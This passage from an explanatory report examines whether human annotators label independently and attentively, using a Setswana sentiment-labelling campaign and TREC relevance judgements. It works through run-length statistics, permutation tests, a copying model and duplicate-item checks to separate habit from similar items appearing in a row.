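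Three people working separately would rarely reach the same tweet within the same minute. If two of them start together and one takes 10 seconds per tweet while the other takes 11, they are a minute apart after 60 tweets. At that rate, to label 901 tweets within a minute of each other, they would have to start together about 15 times or wait for one another as they went.

The shortage of medium gaps supports the same conclusion. If the students had shared an afternoon session but worked at their own pace, many tweets would have had gaps of several minutes, but only 120 had a gap of between a minute and an hour.

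This suggests that the annotators worked in the same room or on a call for part of the campaign. LightTag hid each annotator's labels from the others, but it couldn't stop them from talking or glancing at a neighbour's screen. Talking would also explain why kappa drops from 0.98 to 0.80 as soon as the gap exceeds a minute, then stays at 0.80 for gaps of up to a day. Similar energy levels or a shared reading of the rules should last longer than a minute. The 120 tweets are limited evidence, though, since they may come from only one or two sessions.

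A kappa of 0.98 is also surprisingly high for this task. It means all three students agreed on roughly 880 of the 901 tweets, even though the researchers consider the line between negative and neutral ambiguous. *AfriSenti* (2023), a collection of labelled tweets in African languages, reports Randolph's kappa between 0.40 and 0.75 for every language except Afaan Oromo, which scored lower. By that standard, agreement looks ordinary in the late Setswana batches but exceptionally high in the early ones. Without the 901 tweets, kappa for the rest of the campaign is about 0.68, below the 0.75 threshold for "excellent" on Randolph's scale.

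Agreement is evidence of reliable labels only if labellers reach their answers separately. Krippendorff, in *intercoder agreement with atlas.ti*, therefore requires labellers to work without communicating about the task. If the students did discuss tweets, their early agreement was inflated, and part of the later decline was a return to its normal level.

There is no direct evidence that the three students talked. They may have worked silently in a supervised room, which could have helped them concentrate and improved their labels. Abdulmumin and colleagues describe the work as independent and asynchronous, but they don't explain why all three students labelled a quarter of the tweets within a minute of each other. The explanation matters for other projects because the researchers recommend shared live sessions to raise agreement.

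The labelling software, LightTag, could also have let one labeller's choices influence another's. LightTag's *Execute and manage your NLP annotations with ease* advertises label suggestions that the tool learns from labellers as they work. The researchers don't report whether they switched this feature on. Suggestions are an unlikely explanation, though, since they should improve with more data and raise agreement over time.

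### Deadlines and holidays

Abdulmumin and colleagues think that university deadlines caused the long gaps. They say batches 1 to 3, from 14 to 28 March, fell during normal lectures. Batch 5 coincided with tests and assignments before the quarter ended on 17 April. Batch 7 did not finish until 24 May, the day before the university began winding down student activities for the examinations.

Deadlines could also have harmed the labels directly. A student revising for a test may put off a batch for a week and then rush through it. The deadline would then have caused both the long gap and the poor labels, so closing the gap would not by itself improve the labels.

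The dates match the University of Pretoria's *Calendar 2024*, except that the calendar shows a recess from 21 March to 1 April, so more than half of the days between 14 and 28 March were holiday. This fits the idea that the students did their best work when they had time to spare. They may also have found it easiest to meet during the recess.

Evidence from other students suggests that the time of year has only a small effect. *Many Labs 3* (2016) studied participants across the semester, including 2,696 people from 20 university participant pools, and found weak effects on data quality, stress and mood. But labelling 500 tweets is more work than taking part in a typical psychology study, and an average over thousands of students is weak evidence about three particular ones.

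### How the released log could help

The research group has published 3,555 of the tweets, with details of each person's labelling, in Data Science for Social Impact's *setswana-sentiment* dataset. Other researchers could use those details to test most of these explanations without collecting new labels.

| Explanation | What to look for in the log |
|---|---|
| Long gaps cause disagreement | Within a single batch, tweets with longer gaps have lower agreement |
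| Labellers wore out over the campaign | Agreement falls from batch to batch even among tweets with similar gaps |
| Students conferred | They pause and restart together, and agreement drops abruptly once they are out of step |
| B and C labelled out of habit | Each is outvoted more often during their own long runs than just before or after them |
| Students came to read the rules differently | One of them steadily chooses "negative" more often than the others for the same tweets |

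The gap for a whole tweet is a crude measure, because it depends only on the first and last labels. Every tweet has three pairs of labellers, and each pair has its own gap. In batch 7, two students finished on 24 May, apparently well after the third. If long gaps cause disagreement, those two should agree with each other more than either does with the third. All three labelled the same tweets, so harder tweets could not explain a difference. The two students might simply think alike, though, so the analysis should also check how well they agreed in earlier batches.

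The log has one gap that no analysis can fill. The students never labelled the same tweet twice, so nobody can measure their self-agreement.

The log also cannot show for certain whether the late tweets were harder. New labellers could test this by separately labelling a shuffled sample of early and late tweets. If they disagreed more on the late ones, the tweets themselves would be at least part of the reason agreement fell. Abdulmumin and colleagues instead predict that the same tweets would get a much higher kappa under a better schedule, but they have not had the tweets relabelled.

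## How long runs should be when nobody is tired

To interpret the mean run length of 1.7–1.9 in the last Setswana batches, we need to know how long runs would be if the labellers had judged every tweet attentively. For items in random order, this length is easy to calculate and depends almost entirely on the proportion of each label.

### The average run and the number of long ones

Suppose the tweets come in random order and a labeller judges each one afresh. Knowing her last label then doesn't help to predict her next one. If a share *p* of her labels are neutral, two neighbouring labels are both neutral with probability *p* × *p*, or *p*². Adding up these squares for all the labels gives Σ*p*², the probability that two neighbours match. A new run begins whenever neighbours differ, so among *n* labels

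expected number of runs ≈ *n*(1 − Σ*p*²)

mean run length ≈ 1 / (1 − Σ*p*²)

If an annotator labels 50% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 20% positive, Σ*p*² is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Her runs should average 1 / (1 − 0.38), or about 1.6 labels.

Long runs follow from a similar argument. A run of at least *L* neutral labels starts at a given point if the label before it is not neutral, which has probability 1 − *p*, and the next *L* labels all are, which has probability *p*ᴸ. Multiplying the two and adding up over labels and positions gives

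expected number of runs of at least *L* ≈ *n* Σ*p*ᴸ(1 − *p*)

The table applies both formulas to some possible label mixes.

| Label mix | Mean run length | Runs of five or more per 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Five equally common labels | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| Three equally common labels | 1.50 | 4 |
| 60% / 28% / 12% | 1.83 | 16 |
| Two equally common labels | 2.00 | 16 |
| 80% / 20% | 3.13 | 33 |
| 95% / 5% | 10.5 | 19 |

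Once one label dominates, the number of long runs can fall even as the longest run grows. A label with a 95% share produces fewer long runs than one with an 80% share, because the runs merge into fewer, longer ones. Someone who pressed "neutral" 500 times in a row would have only one run of five or more, fewer than almost any careful labeller would have.

### The longest run

The longest run is the easiest figure to spot in a log, and survey researchers use cut-offs for it too. For a balanced two-way choice, the formula for the expected number of runs of *L* or more identical labels simplifies to *n* / 2ᴸ, where *n* is the number of labels. For 200 labels, that is about six runs of five or more, three of six or more, and 0.8 of eight or more. The longest run should be near the length at which the expected number drops below one, and by a fuller calculation it averages about eight.

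An individual labeller's longest run will often be some way from that average, because it depends on a single lucky stretch. Gordon, Schilling and Waterman (1986), in *An Extreme Value Theory for Long Head Runs*, showed that the longest run of heads in a series of coin tosses behaves much like the largest of many independent random waiting times. Doubling the number of labels adds about one to the expected longest run but leaves its standard deviation at about 1.9. In 200 balanced labels, the longest run is between 6 and 11 about nine times in ten, and roughly one attentive labeller in six has a run of ten or more.

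Ba, Mancenido and colleagues (2024), in *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection*, simulated spammers who repeat one answer, and used a formula from Schilling (1990) to decide how long their runs should be. The real workers judged whether two photographs showed the same person. For 80 judgements, the researchers calculated an expected longest run of six, and they gave their simulated spammers a run of at least ten. The formula treats "match" and "mismatch" as equally common, and even then about 7% of attentive workers would have a run of ten or more. If 80% of the pairs were matches, a careful worker would typically have one or two such runs.

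### The Setswana runs against chance

The published Setswana totals are 520 positive, 1,445 negative and 1,489 neutral tweets, or 15%, 42% and 43%. Abdulmumin and colleagues don't report a chance baseline, but the formulas give one from these totals. Mean run length should be about 1.62, and each batch of 500 should contain about eight runs of five or more. A careful labeller would produce such a run roughly once every 60 tweets, so a single one is very weak evidence of fatigue. The count in one batch could easily be as low as 3 or as high as 13 by chance.

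Statisticians use the runs test to judge whether a sequence has unusually few runs. The original version handles two kinds of label. Chun (2019), in *Generalized run tests for statistical process control*, extended tests based on the number of runs and on the longest run to any number of classes, with factory quality control in mind. A program for the statistical language R, *R/runs.ncat.R*, calculates the variance of the number of runs as

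*n* [Σ*p*² − 2Σ*p*³ + (Σ*p*²)²]

For 500 labels with the Setswana mix, this gives 309 expected runs and a standard deviation of about 10. About 95% of attentive labellers would have a mean run length between 1.52 and 1.73. A mean of 1.7 in the late batches would be normal, but 1.9 would be very unlikely if the label mix had stayed the same.

Runs in the practice tweets averaged 1.4–1.5 labels, below the expected 1.62, so part of the later increase may just have brought the labellers up to the expected level. A low start like this can easily happen by chance in 65 tweets. A more even mix of labels in the practice tweets would also explain it, since three equally common labels give a mean run length of 1.5.

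However, these totals are majority votes for the whole campaign, and a proper baseline needs each labeller's own mix of labels in each batch. The totals also leave out the roughly 3% of tweets that were mixed, indeterminate or fully disputed, and including them could lower the baseline by up to 0.06. More importantly, the mix may have changed. A labeller who called 60% of the tweets in batch 7 neutral, 33% negative and 7% positive would have a mean run length of 1.9 without copying any labels.

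Chance alone can set off an alert that Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend. They suggest an alert when mean run length passes a simple threshold, such as 1.8, so that the team can discuss the labels or take a break. A batch that is 60% neutral, 28% negative and 12% positive would set it off, because its chance value is 1.83. In a task with only two labels, the chance value is at least 2, so the alert would go off for nearly everyone. A false alarm does little harm if it only leads to a short conversation, but a team will soon ignore an alert that goes off constantly.

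Dividing each labeller's mean run length by the length expected by chance from their own label mix would work better than the fixed threshold. A ratio near 1 is ordinary for any task. The calculation needs only the log that the threshold already requires.

### Shuffling a labeller's own labels

The same comparison is possible without any formula. A permutation test keeps a labeller's labels but shuffles their order, which shows how many runs those particular labels would produce by chance:

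1. Take one labeller's labels from one batch or session, in the order of submission, and count the runs.
2. Shuffle the labels at random and count the runs again.
3. Repeat the shuffle several thousand times.
4. Find the share of shuffles with as few runs as the real sequence, or fewer. This share is the p-value.

A p-value of 0.01 means that only 1 shuffle in 100 had so few runs. With only ten labels, we can check every possible order. The sequence N N N P P N N N N P has four runs, and its seven Ns and three Ps can appear in 120 different orders. Of these, 34 have four runs or fewer, so the p-value is 34 / 120, or 0.28. Slight clumping like this is common in random orders.

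Ritzwoller and Romano (2019) used tests of this kind in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* to examine whether basketball players score in streaks. They proved that, for sequences of two outcomes, only a permutation test keeps the false alarm rate at exactly the chosen level whatever the success rate.

Shuffling also corrects for a bias in more direct measures of streakiness. One such measure compares the share of heads after three heads in a row with the share after three tails in a row. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the first share is on average 8 percentage points lower, because the measure is biased in short sequences. When Ritzwoller and Romano ignored this bias, a test designed to give 5% false alarms gave only 2%, and it would miss more genuine streaks. Shuffled sequences have the same bias as the real one, so comparing them cancels it out.

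The test assumes that the items came in random order. If a batch contains 20 tweets in a row about the same power cut, an attentive labeller may call all 20 negative, and shuffling will make her look careless. Regression models that account for each item's content work better in that case. Even with a random order, it is safer to shuffle within each session and combine the results, because if the whole campaign is shuffled together, any difference between early and late batches will show up as clumping.

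### What shuffling can't detect

Shuffling can detect a labeller who repeats her last answer, but it rarely detects one who falls back on a fixed default. Suppose a labeller drifts from the overall Setswana mix to 70% neutral, 25% negative and 5% positive, regardless of her previous label. Her mean run length rises from 1.62 to 2.25, but the shuffled versions of her labels have the same mean, so the test does not flag her. If she always presses "neutral", every shuffle is identical to the original and the p-value is 1.

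If the change happens halfway through a batch, the neutral labels will be concentrated in the second half, and shuffling will spread them out. But the same shift in the middle of 500 labels would only lower the expected number of runs from 280 to about 266. That is a difference of 1.4 standard deviations, which the test would detect less than half the time. Comparing the label mix of early and late items would be much more sensitive, provided the items came in random order.

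Random guessing is even harder to detect. Ba and colleagues calculated how often each answer followed each other answer, then compared the result with three patterns of careless work. They set their thresholds so that the method would wrongly flag 5% of simulated credible workers. It missed only 0.4% of the simulated workers who stuck to one answer and 5.5% of those who alternated, but 82% of those who guessed at random. When they raised the number of tasks to 2,000, it still missed 44% of the random guessers. If the right answers come in random order, a careful worker's sequence looks random too, so the order of the labels is little evidence of guessing.

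### A simple model of copying

To estimate how much copying there was, which a p-value doesn't show, suppose a labeller repeats her last label a share *s* of the time, whatever the item, and otherwise judges the item properly. Statisticians call this a discrete autoregressive model of order 1, or DAR(1). *A Bivariate DAR(1) model for ordinal time series* (Nalpantidi and Karlis, 2025) describes its main properties, including that copying leaves the overall label mix unchanged.

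A run can now end only if the labeller judges the next item, with probability 1 − *s*, and then chooses a different label, with probability 1 − Σ*p*². So

mean run length ≈ 1 / [(1 − *s*)(1 − Σ*p*²)]

For the Setswana mix, few people would notice a rise in mean run length from 1.62 to 1.9 by eye, but it implies that 1 − *s* is 1.62 / 1.9, or 0.85, so *s* is about 0.15. In a batch of 500, the labeller would have copied about 73 labels. Some copies would be right by luck, because neighbouring tweets deserve the same label 38% of the time. The other 45 or so, about 9% of the batch, would differ from the labels she would have given after reading the tweets.

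The model also shows that a fixed alarm at 1.8, which is too sensitive for tasks with two labels, is not sensitive enough for tasks with five. When the five labels are equally common, the chance value is only 1.25, and a labeller would have to copy about 31% of her labels to reach 1.8.

The model assumes that labellers copy at a constant rate, though fatigue should make that rate rise. It also allows only for repetition, so it can't describe someone who avoids "neutral" because she feels she has used it too often lately. Her runs would be shorter than chance predicts, and her avoidance could hide some copying. And *s* will include anything else that makes neighbouring labels alike, such as similar tweets in a row.

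Comparing labels further apart can help rule out some of these alternatives. *A comparison of statistical models for short categorical or ordinal time series* gives the correlation between labels *h* places apart in this model as *s* to the power *h*. With *s* at 0.15, the correlation is 0.15 for neighbours and about 0.02 for labels two places apart. In the Setswana example, neighbours would match 47% of the time, labels two apart 40%, and labels further apart close to the chance rate of 38%. If labels ten places apart still matched much more often than shuffled ones, a drift in the label mix or in the tweets would be a better explanation than copying.

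### How many labels a test needs

For a balanced two-way choice, a copying share of *s* raises the probability of a repeat from 1/2 to 1/2 + *s*/2. Putting this into the sample-size formula from Ritzwoller and Romano gives the number of labels needed for an 80% chance of detecting the copying, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

*n* ≈ (2.49 / *s*)²

The table adds approximate figures for the Setswana mix, based on the variance from the runs test.

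| Share of labels copied | Labels needed, balanced two-way choice | Labels needed, Setswana mix |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 40 |
| 15% | 275 | 160 |
| 10% | 620 | 350 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 1,400 |

A batch of 500 tweets is large enough to reveal a labeller who copies 15% of the time, but not one who copies 5%. Pooling several labellers helps only if most of them copy. If only half do, the pooled test needs four times as many labels.

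The choice of statistic also matters. Counting only runs of five or more, the second measure that Abdulmumin and colleagues used, ignores much of the evidence. With 15% copying, the expected number of such runs per batch rises from 8 to about 14, a little over two standard deviations, while the total number of runs falls by more than four standard deviations. Ritzwoller and Romano's results for a balanced choice imply that a test that uses only what follows four identical outcomes needs eight times as many observations as one that uses every neighbouring pair, if each outcome depends only on the previous one. The first test does better if the dependence starts only after four identical outcomes. Nobody knows which pattern tired labellers follow, so it makes sense to report both the number of long runs and the total number of runs.

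Streaks are hard to detect in a small sample. In one basketball experiment, 26 college players took about 100 shots each, and only one was clearly streaky across most of the tests. He made 16 shots in a row just after missing 15 out of 18. But Ritzwoller and Romano argue that the experiment was too small to detect streaks of a realistic size, so the other 25 players may have been streaky too. A test on 100 balanced labels has a similar weakness, since it would fail in more than half of cases to detect a labeller who copied 15% of the time.

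### False alarms when many people are monitored

A platform that tests every labeller will sometimes flag careful ones by chance. If ten careful people each take a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one of them fails is about 40%. Testing three labellers in each of seven batches, as one could with the Setswana log, takes 21 tests and raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 66% if the tests are independent.

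Ritzwoller and Romano deal with this by making the standard stricter. They rank the p-values from lowest to highest and compare the *i*-th of *m* with

1 − 0.95^(1/(*m* − *i* + 1))

They stop at the first p-value that is too high. With 21 tests, the lowest p-value has to be under 0.0024. Against a baseline of 1.62, a mean run length of 1.8 in a batch of 500 would pass, but 1.75 would not. The method assumes that the tests are independent, which is doubtful when several people label the same tweets in the same order, because a chance cluster of negative tweets would lengthen everyone's runs. Shuffling the tweets while keeping every labeller's label attached to each tweet would allow for this.

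A test strict enough to avoid wrongly flagging anyone among thousands of labellers will miss most of the biased ones. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, limited the share of flagged labellers who were unbiased. They looked for people who, when comparing two items, favoured one side of the screen, either always or only when tired or unsure. Their method gives each labeller a statistical decoy and uses the number of decoys that look biased to estimate how many real labellers were flagged by mistake. In simulations with 100 unbiased and 50 biased labellers and a 10% limit, it found at least 48 of the 50 on average, and between 10% and 13% of those it flagged were unbiased.

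This method tests whether a labeller's choices depend on position, without using runs. The items appear on random sides, so a careful labeller's choices shouldn't depend on position. The method can detect a fixed preference for "left", which shuffling would miss. In one real dataset it flagged 17 people, including one who had clicked left 63 times and never right, and another whose split of 32 to 48 would not have stood out by eye.

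Checking the same person after every batch adds another chance of a false alarm each time. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) presents a test that allows for this. It works like a bet against the claim that the labels are in random order. The stake starts at 1, and if the order is random, its expected value never exceeds 1, no matter when the team stops. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so a team can check after every label and raise the alarm at 20. No such test can detect every departure from random order, so Ramdas and colleagues designed theirs for sequences in which each label depends on the one before, as it would if a labeller were copying.

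## Separating habit from similar items in a row

Comparing a labeller's runs with chance, as in the previous section, works only if the items come in random order, and often they don't. Sorting news articles by date puts several reports of one event together, and sorting web pages by when they were collected puts pages from one site together. Neighbouring items then tend to have the same correct label.

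This effect can be large. At the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations of search systems, paid assessors read documents in order of identification number and decide whether each is relevant to a search topic. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, examined two collections of web pages. In gov2, assessors judged 20% of documents relevant, but 42% of those that came straight after a relevant one. In wt10g, the figures were 4% and 29%. If copying alone were responsible, the simple copying model implies that assessors repeated over a quarter of their labels without judging the document. That is hard to believe of trained assessors, and the order of the pages offers another explanation.

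*Relatively Relevant* (Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin, 2010) reports a preliminary study of gov2 that tried to remove the most obvious sources of clustering by comparing only documents of the same file type from different websites. Relevant documents were still closer together than irrelevant ones. But the researchers accept that the order of the documents may be related to relevance in some other way. For example, a program that follows links may visit several sites on the same subject in a row.

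A team can check whether a long run comes from the labeller or from the items by holding the correct answer fixed in a regression, showing people the same item twice, or comparing people who saw the items in the same order.

### Holding the correct answer fixed

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether the previous label helps to predict the next one when the correct answer is already in the model:

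label = β₀ + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × correct answer + noise

If neighbouring labels match only because the items deserve the same label, the correct answers account for the match and β₁ should be zero. A positive β₁ means labellers drift towards their last label, and a negative one means they move away from it. For yes-or-no labels, the researchers used a logistic version, in which β₁ is a change in log-odds.

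This control depends on accurate expert labels. Suppose experts label 20 consecutive tweets about a power cut "neutral", but each contains a hint of complaint. A labeller who notices the hint will label all 20 "negative", and her run will look like habit in the regression. Random order prevents this, and the items in Mathur and colleagues' datasets were in random order.

Differences between labellers can also look like habit. If one person says "yes" to 80% of items and another to 20%, the pooled data will show serial dependence even if neither tends to repeat their previous label. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2014), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, warn that subtracting each person's average overcorrects. It makes any two decisions by the same person negatively correlated, because labels above the average must be balanced by labels below it. One solution is to leave the current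 label out of the average, as Mathur and colleagues did for two yes-or-no tasks.

In these tasks, crowdworkers judged whether one sentence followed from another, or which of two events happened first. Ten people labelled each set of 20 sentence pairs or 10 event pairs. The table gives β₁ for all workers, for those who didn't give every item in a set the same label, and for those who matched the experts at least 60% of the time.

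| Task | All workers | Without one-label workers | At least 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence follow? | −0.102 | −0.192 | −0.169 |
| Which event came first? | +0.198 | −0.511 | −0.567 |

Only the figures in the last two columns are statistically significant, and they mean that competent workers alternated labels more than chance would predict. With a coefficient of −0.567, a worker who would otherwise label an event pair either way equally often would repeat her last label about 43% of the time instead of 50%. For the sentence task, the figure is 48%.

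The paper's text describes both estimates for all workers as negative, but its table gives +0.198 for the event task. That estimate could be due to chance, but it suggests how a few people who always press the same button can hide everyone else's tendency to alternate. Removing those people also biases the estimate slightly downward, because it removes the longest possible runs. The bias should be small if the two answers are about equally common, since an attentive worker would rarely give ten identical labels.

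Short tasks can also make labels seem to alternate, through the same bias that shuffling corrects in measures of streakiness. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, calculate that in three tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads after a head averages 5/12, not 1/2. For ten tosses, it averages about 45%. A team that calculated how often "yes" follows "yes" in each ten-item set, then averaged the results, would find alternation that wasn't there. Pooling the labels from many sets, as Mathur and colleagues did, largely avoids this bias.

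### Serial dependence in translation scores

The same researchers found the opposite pattern in a third dataset, where workers scored on a 100-point scale how much of the original meaning a machine translation preserved. There were 12 tasks of 100 sentences, and at least 15 people did each task. The tasks contained hidden checks, such as deliberately damaged translations and repeats. Workers who clearly failed were rejected, and Mathur and colleagues divided the rest into "good" and "moderate" according to how reliably they scored the damaged versions lower.

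| Part of the task | Good | Moderate | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.192 |
| First third | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.179 |
| Middle third | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.173 |
| Last third | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.225 |

The scores are in standard deviations from each worker's own average. If a good worker scored one translation a standard deviation higher, her next score rose by only 0.03. The previous score had about 4% as much influence as the translation's quality for good workers and 75% as much for rejected workers, partly because quality affected the rejected workers' scores much less. This is fairly strong evidence that serial dependence and poor work go together, since the hidden checks didn't measure serial dependence.

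The figure for good workers is probably too low. The researchers had no expert scores for the translations, so they used the average score from workers who had all seen the same order. If an excellent translation raises everyone's score for the next one, that average rises too, and the regression treats the shared rise as a difference in translation quality.

Among good workers, dependence fell by about two thirds between the first and last parts of the task, although fatigue should have increased it. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people were still working out how to use the scale at the start. At Bing, the influence of a session's first label also faded early. The rejected workers showed no steady trend, but their dependence was highest in the last third.

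Mathur and colleagues also looked for dependence in ratings of the emotions in news headlines. They found none for any single emotion, perhaps because workers gave six other ratings before returning to the same emotion. The dataset was also small, with 1,000 ratings per emotion.

### Why careful people alternate

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a random sequence should even out within a few steps. After three positive tweets, a labeller may feel that a negative one is due and read the next tweet with that expectation. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary urn of five black and five white balls. Someone who draws a black ball and doesn't put it back has a 4 in 9 (44%) chance of drawing another. Someone who thinks of random cases this way expects too few repeats. Their decision depends on both this expectation and the evidence in the case, so the expectation matters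 most when the evidence is unclear.

The researchers found this pattern in decisions with much higher stakes than labelling. In 150,357 asylum cases in the United States, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. The effect rose to 3.3 points when both cases came on the same day and were of the same type, excluding judges who almost always granted or almost always refused asylum to applicants like the current one. In baseball, researchers can check an umpire's calls against the measured position of each pitch. Umpires were 1.5 points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one, and the effect was twice as large for pitches near the edge of the strike zone.

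A contrast effect also reduces repetition, but by changing how the annotator sees the next item. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that, after scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, they became more sensitive to objectivity and gave the following texts lower subjectivity scores. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) describes a similar result from a 2013 experiment by Scholer and others, in which people who began with poor documents gave higher scores to later ones. That experiment used only three search topics with 48 documents each, according to *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (Sakai, Tao and colleagues, 2023).

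Assimilation works in the other direction. A labeller notices what two neighbouring items have in common and moves the second score towards the first, which lengthens runs. This could explain the positive dependence in the translation scores of workers who passed the checks.

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue tried to distinguish the gambler's fallacy, which depends on the previous decision, from contrast, which depends on the quality of the previous case. In asylum and loan decisions, an exceptionally strong previous case did not make approval less likely once they held the previous decision fixed. This favours the gambler's fallacy, but the 2016 version of their paper says that they cannot completely rule out contrast.

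Labellers may also have a total number of relevant documents in mind. TREC's organisers discard topics with too few or too many, and the assessors often help develop the topics. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that an assessor who has just accepted several documents in a row may become stricter to keep the total reasonable.

All of these tendencies except assimilation can hide autopilot labelling. Suppose a labeller copies her last label 12% of the time without looking. On the other items, she alternates as much as the competent workers did on evenly balanced event pairs, and so repeats herself 43% of the time. Her overall repeat rate is

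0.12 + 0.88 × 0.43 ≈ 0.50

That is exactly what chance predicts for two equally common labels. A normal mean run length therefore doesn't rule out copying.

### Showing the same item twice

When two items are duplicates, a difference in their labels can't come from their content, and no one needs to know the right label to detect it. Scholer and colleagues realised that TREC's collections already contained many duplicates, such as copied web pages and repeated news reports. One assessor normally judges all the documents for a topic, so if two copies get different labels, the assessor has usually been inconsistent.

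The researchers searched for pairs of documents with a cosine similarity (a measure of shared wording, with a maximum of 1) of at least 0.9. They checked 58 of the duplicates in wt10g by hand, and all but two were real. The distances in the table are the average number of documents between the two copies.

| Collection | Pairs with different labels | Distance, same label | Distance, different labels |
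|---|---|---|---|
| News, TREC-1 to 3 | 15% | 64 | 79 |
| News, TREC-6 | 16% | 32 | 133 |
| News, TREC-7 and 8 | 19% | 61 | 83 |
| Web, wt10g | 17–19% | 207 | 457 |
| Web, gov2 | 19–24% | 131 | 213 |

For the web collections, the lower percentage counts only changes between relevant and irrelevant, while the higher one also counts changes between "partially relevant" and "highly relevant". All the percentages leave out pairs in which the assessor judged both copies irrelevant, so the rate for all duplicates would be lower. The rate varied widely by topic and reached 79% in one.

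Most of the inconsistency involved borderline documents, on which even a careful assessor could easily waver. Of the inconsistent pairs, 82% in wt10g and 72% in gov2 were split between "not relevant" and "partially relevant".

In every collection, inconsistent pairs were further apart on average than consistent ones, although the difference was statistically significant only for TREC-6, wt10g and gov2. Sanderson and colleagues argue that occasional slips should be equally common at any distance, so the assessors' idea of relevance must have shifted. But an assessor who sees a copy soon after the original may recognise it and repeat the label. Close pairs would then look consistent even if her standards changed just as fast.

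When the two copies of a document received the same label, the assessor was more likely to have seen a similar document shortly before the second copy. This result also fits both explanations, because the similar document may have reminded her of her standard or of her earlier answer. The copies in a duplicate test therefore need to be far enough apart that the assessor is unlikely to recognise the second, and matching labels do not prove that she read it.

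For the TREC-6 topics, another group found relevant documents by entering their own search queries, and only 8% of duplicate pairs had different labels, compared with 16% under the usual procedure. Search results tend to put similar documents close together, so the assessors had less time to forget or change their standard. However, the two groups judged different sets of documents, which could also have affected the rates.

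The direction in which labels change can provide further evidence. If tired labellers fall back on a default, their labels on late repeats should mostly change towards it. Among the hidden repeats in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the study of antithesis, one labeller changed to "annoying" three times and away from it four times. The other changed to it twice and never away from it. These numbers are too small to show a drift, so a team using this test needs many more repeats of items near the boundary.

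### Inertia or clustering

Scholer and colleagues also used duplicates to test for "inertia", their term for a tendency to keep giving the same label. They looked at pairs of duplicates that had received different labels. Since the content had barely changed, something else must have affected the second judgement, so they checked whether it tended to match the label given to the item judged just before it.

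An assessor might accept a page about flood insurance, then reject a copy of it two hundred documents later, just after rejecting an unrelated page. If she rejects copies of pages she had accepted more often after such a rejection than she does overall, the preceding label may be influencing her.

| Label of the second copy | Overall | After a document with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 10.6% | 13.5% |
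| Relevant | 3.0% | 8.0% |

Both increases are statistically significant. The paper doesn't explain what the percentages are shares of, but the overall figures add up to only 13.6%, so they can't be shares of the inconsistent pairs alone. The results come from gov2. The authors say wt10g had too few inconsistent pairs for a firm conclusion, although in their closing section they treat inertia as established in both collections.

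The test counters the simplest version of the clustering explanation. Relevant documents may sit next to each other, but that doesn't explain why an assessor would accept one copy of a page and reject the other. However, three weaknesses in the test make it hard to conclude that the previous label caused the difference.

Differences between topics could produce the same result. In a topic with many relevant documents, a copy is more likely to follow a relevant document, and the assessor may also be more willing to change a label to "relevant". Mixing such topics with stricter ones would then make neighbouring labels appear to influence each other. A comparison within topics would remove this problem, but the researchers don't report one.

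Some pages also have several copies. If an assessor accepts the first copy and later rejects two more in a row, the third label matches the second because both are for the same page. A page with 20 copies produces 190 pairs, so a few heavily copied pages could strongly affect the results. The significance test would also overstate the evidence if it treated those pairs as independent.

Finally, an assessor's standard may change slowly. If she becomes more lenient for an hour, she may read both a borderline copy and the document before it properly and accept both. The labels would then show inertia even though she did not simply repeat the previous label.

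A planned experiment could avoid most of these problems. A team could show each labeller two copies of the same item, far apart, one just after she accepts an item and the other just after she rejects one, with the order chosen at random. If labellers accepted the copies at different rates over many such pairs, the difference would have to come from what they saw or did immediately before. The cause could still be assimilation rather than habit, but it could not be the clustering of similar items.

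### Rankings from early and late judgements

If assessors' standards shift, early and late judgements might favour different search systems. Scholer and colleagues divided each topic's relevant documents into an early and a late half and ranked the systems using each half. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. A tau of 0.6 means that the two rankings order 20% of the pairs of systems differently.

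For gov2, tau was 0.609, while 1,000 random splits of the same judgements gave values between 0.764 and 0.946. In the five news evaluations, tau ranged from 0.396 to 0.664, again significantly lower than for random splits. The lowest value was for TREC-8, where only three systems ranked in the top ten with both halves of the judgements.

These are large changes, but the assessors may not have caused them. Sorting by identification number groups news articles by source, so the early half contained more from the Associated Press and the late half more from the Los Angeles Times. Some systems may have handled one source better. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, and had already limited the gov2 analysis to ordinary web pages because PDF files were concentrated near the end.

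The results for wt10g also suggest that inconsistent judging wasn't the main cause. Its duplicates were judged about as inconsistently as those in the other collections, yet one of its two evaluations showed no significant difference from random splits, and the difference in the other was only just significant.

### Comparing people who saw the same order

If similar items cause a run, other people who label them in the same order should have runs in the same places. A simple test is to compare each of a labeller's labels with her own label for the previous item and with a colleague's label for that item. If neither person repeats labels out of habit, and they use the labels at similar rates and are about equally accurate, she should match both equally often. Habit would make her match her own previous label more often.

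Suppose chance predicts that 38% of neighbouring labels will match. A labeller matches her colleague's label for the previous item 42% of the time and her own 52% of the time. Similarity between neighbouring items can account for roughly four points of the excess, and the other ten are specific to her. Those ten points may not all come from copying, though. If she thinks every complaint about a power cut is negative and her colleague considers them neutral, her run of negative labels reflects a stable opinion.

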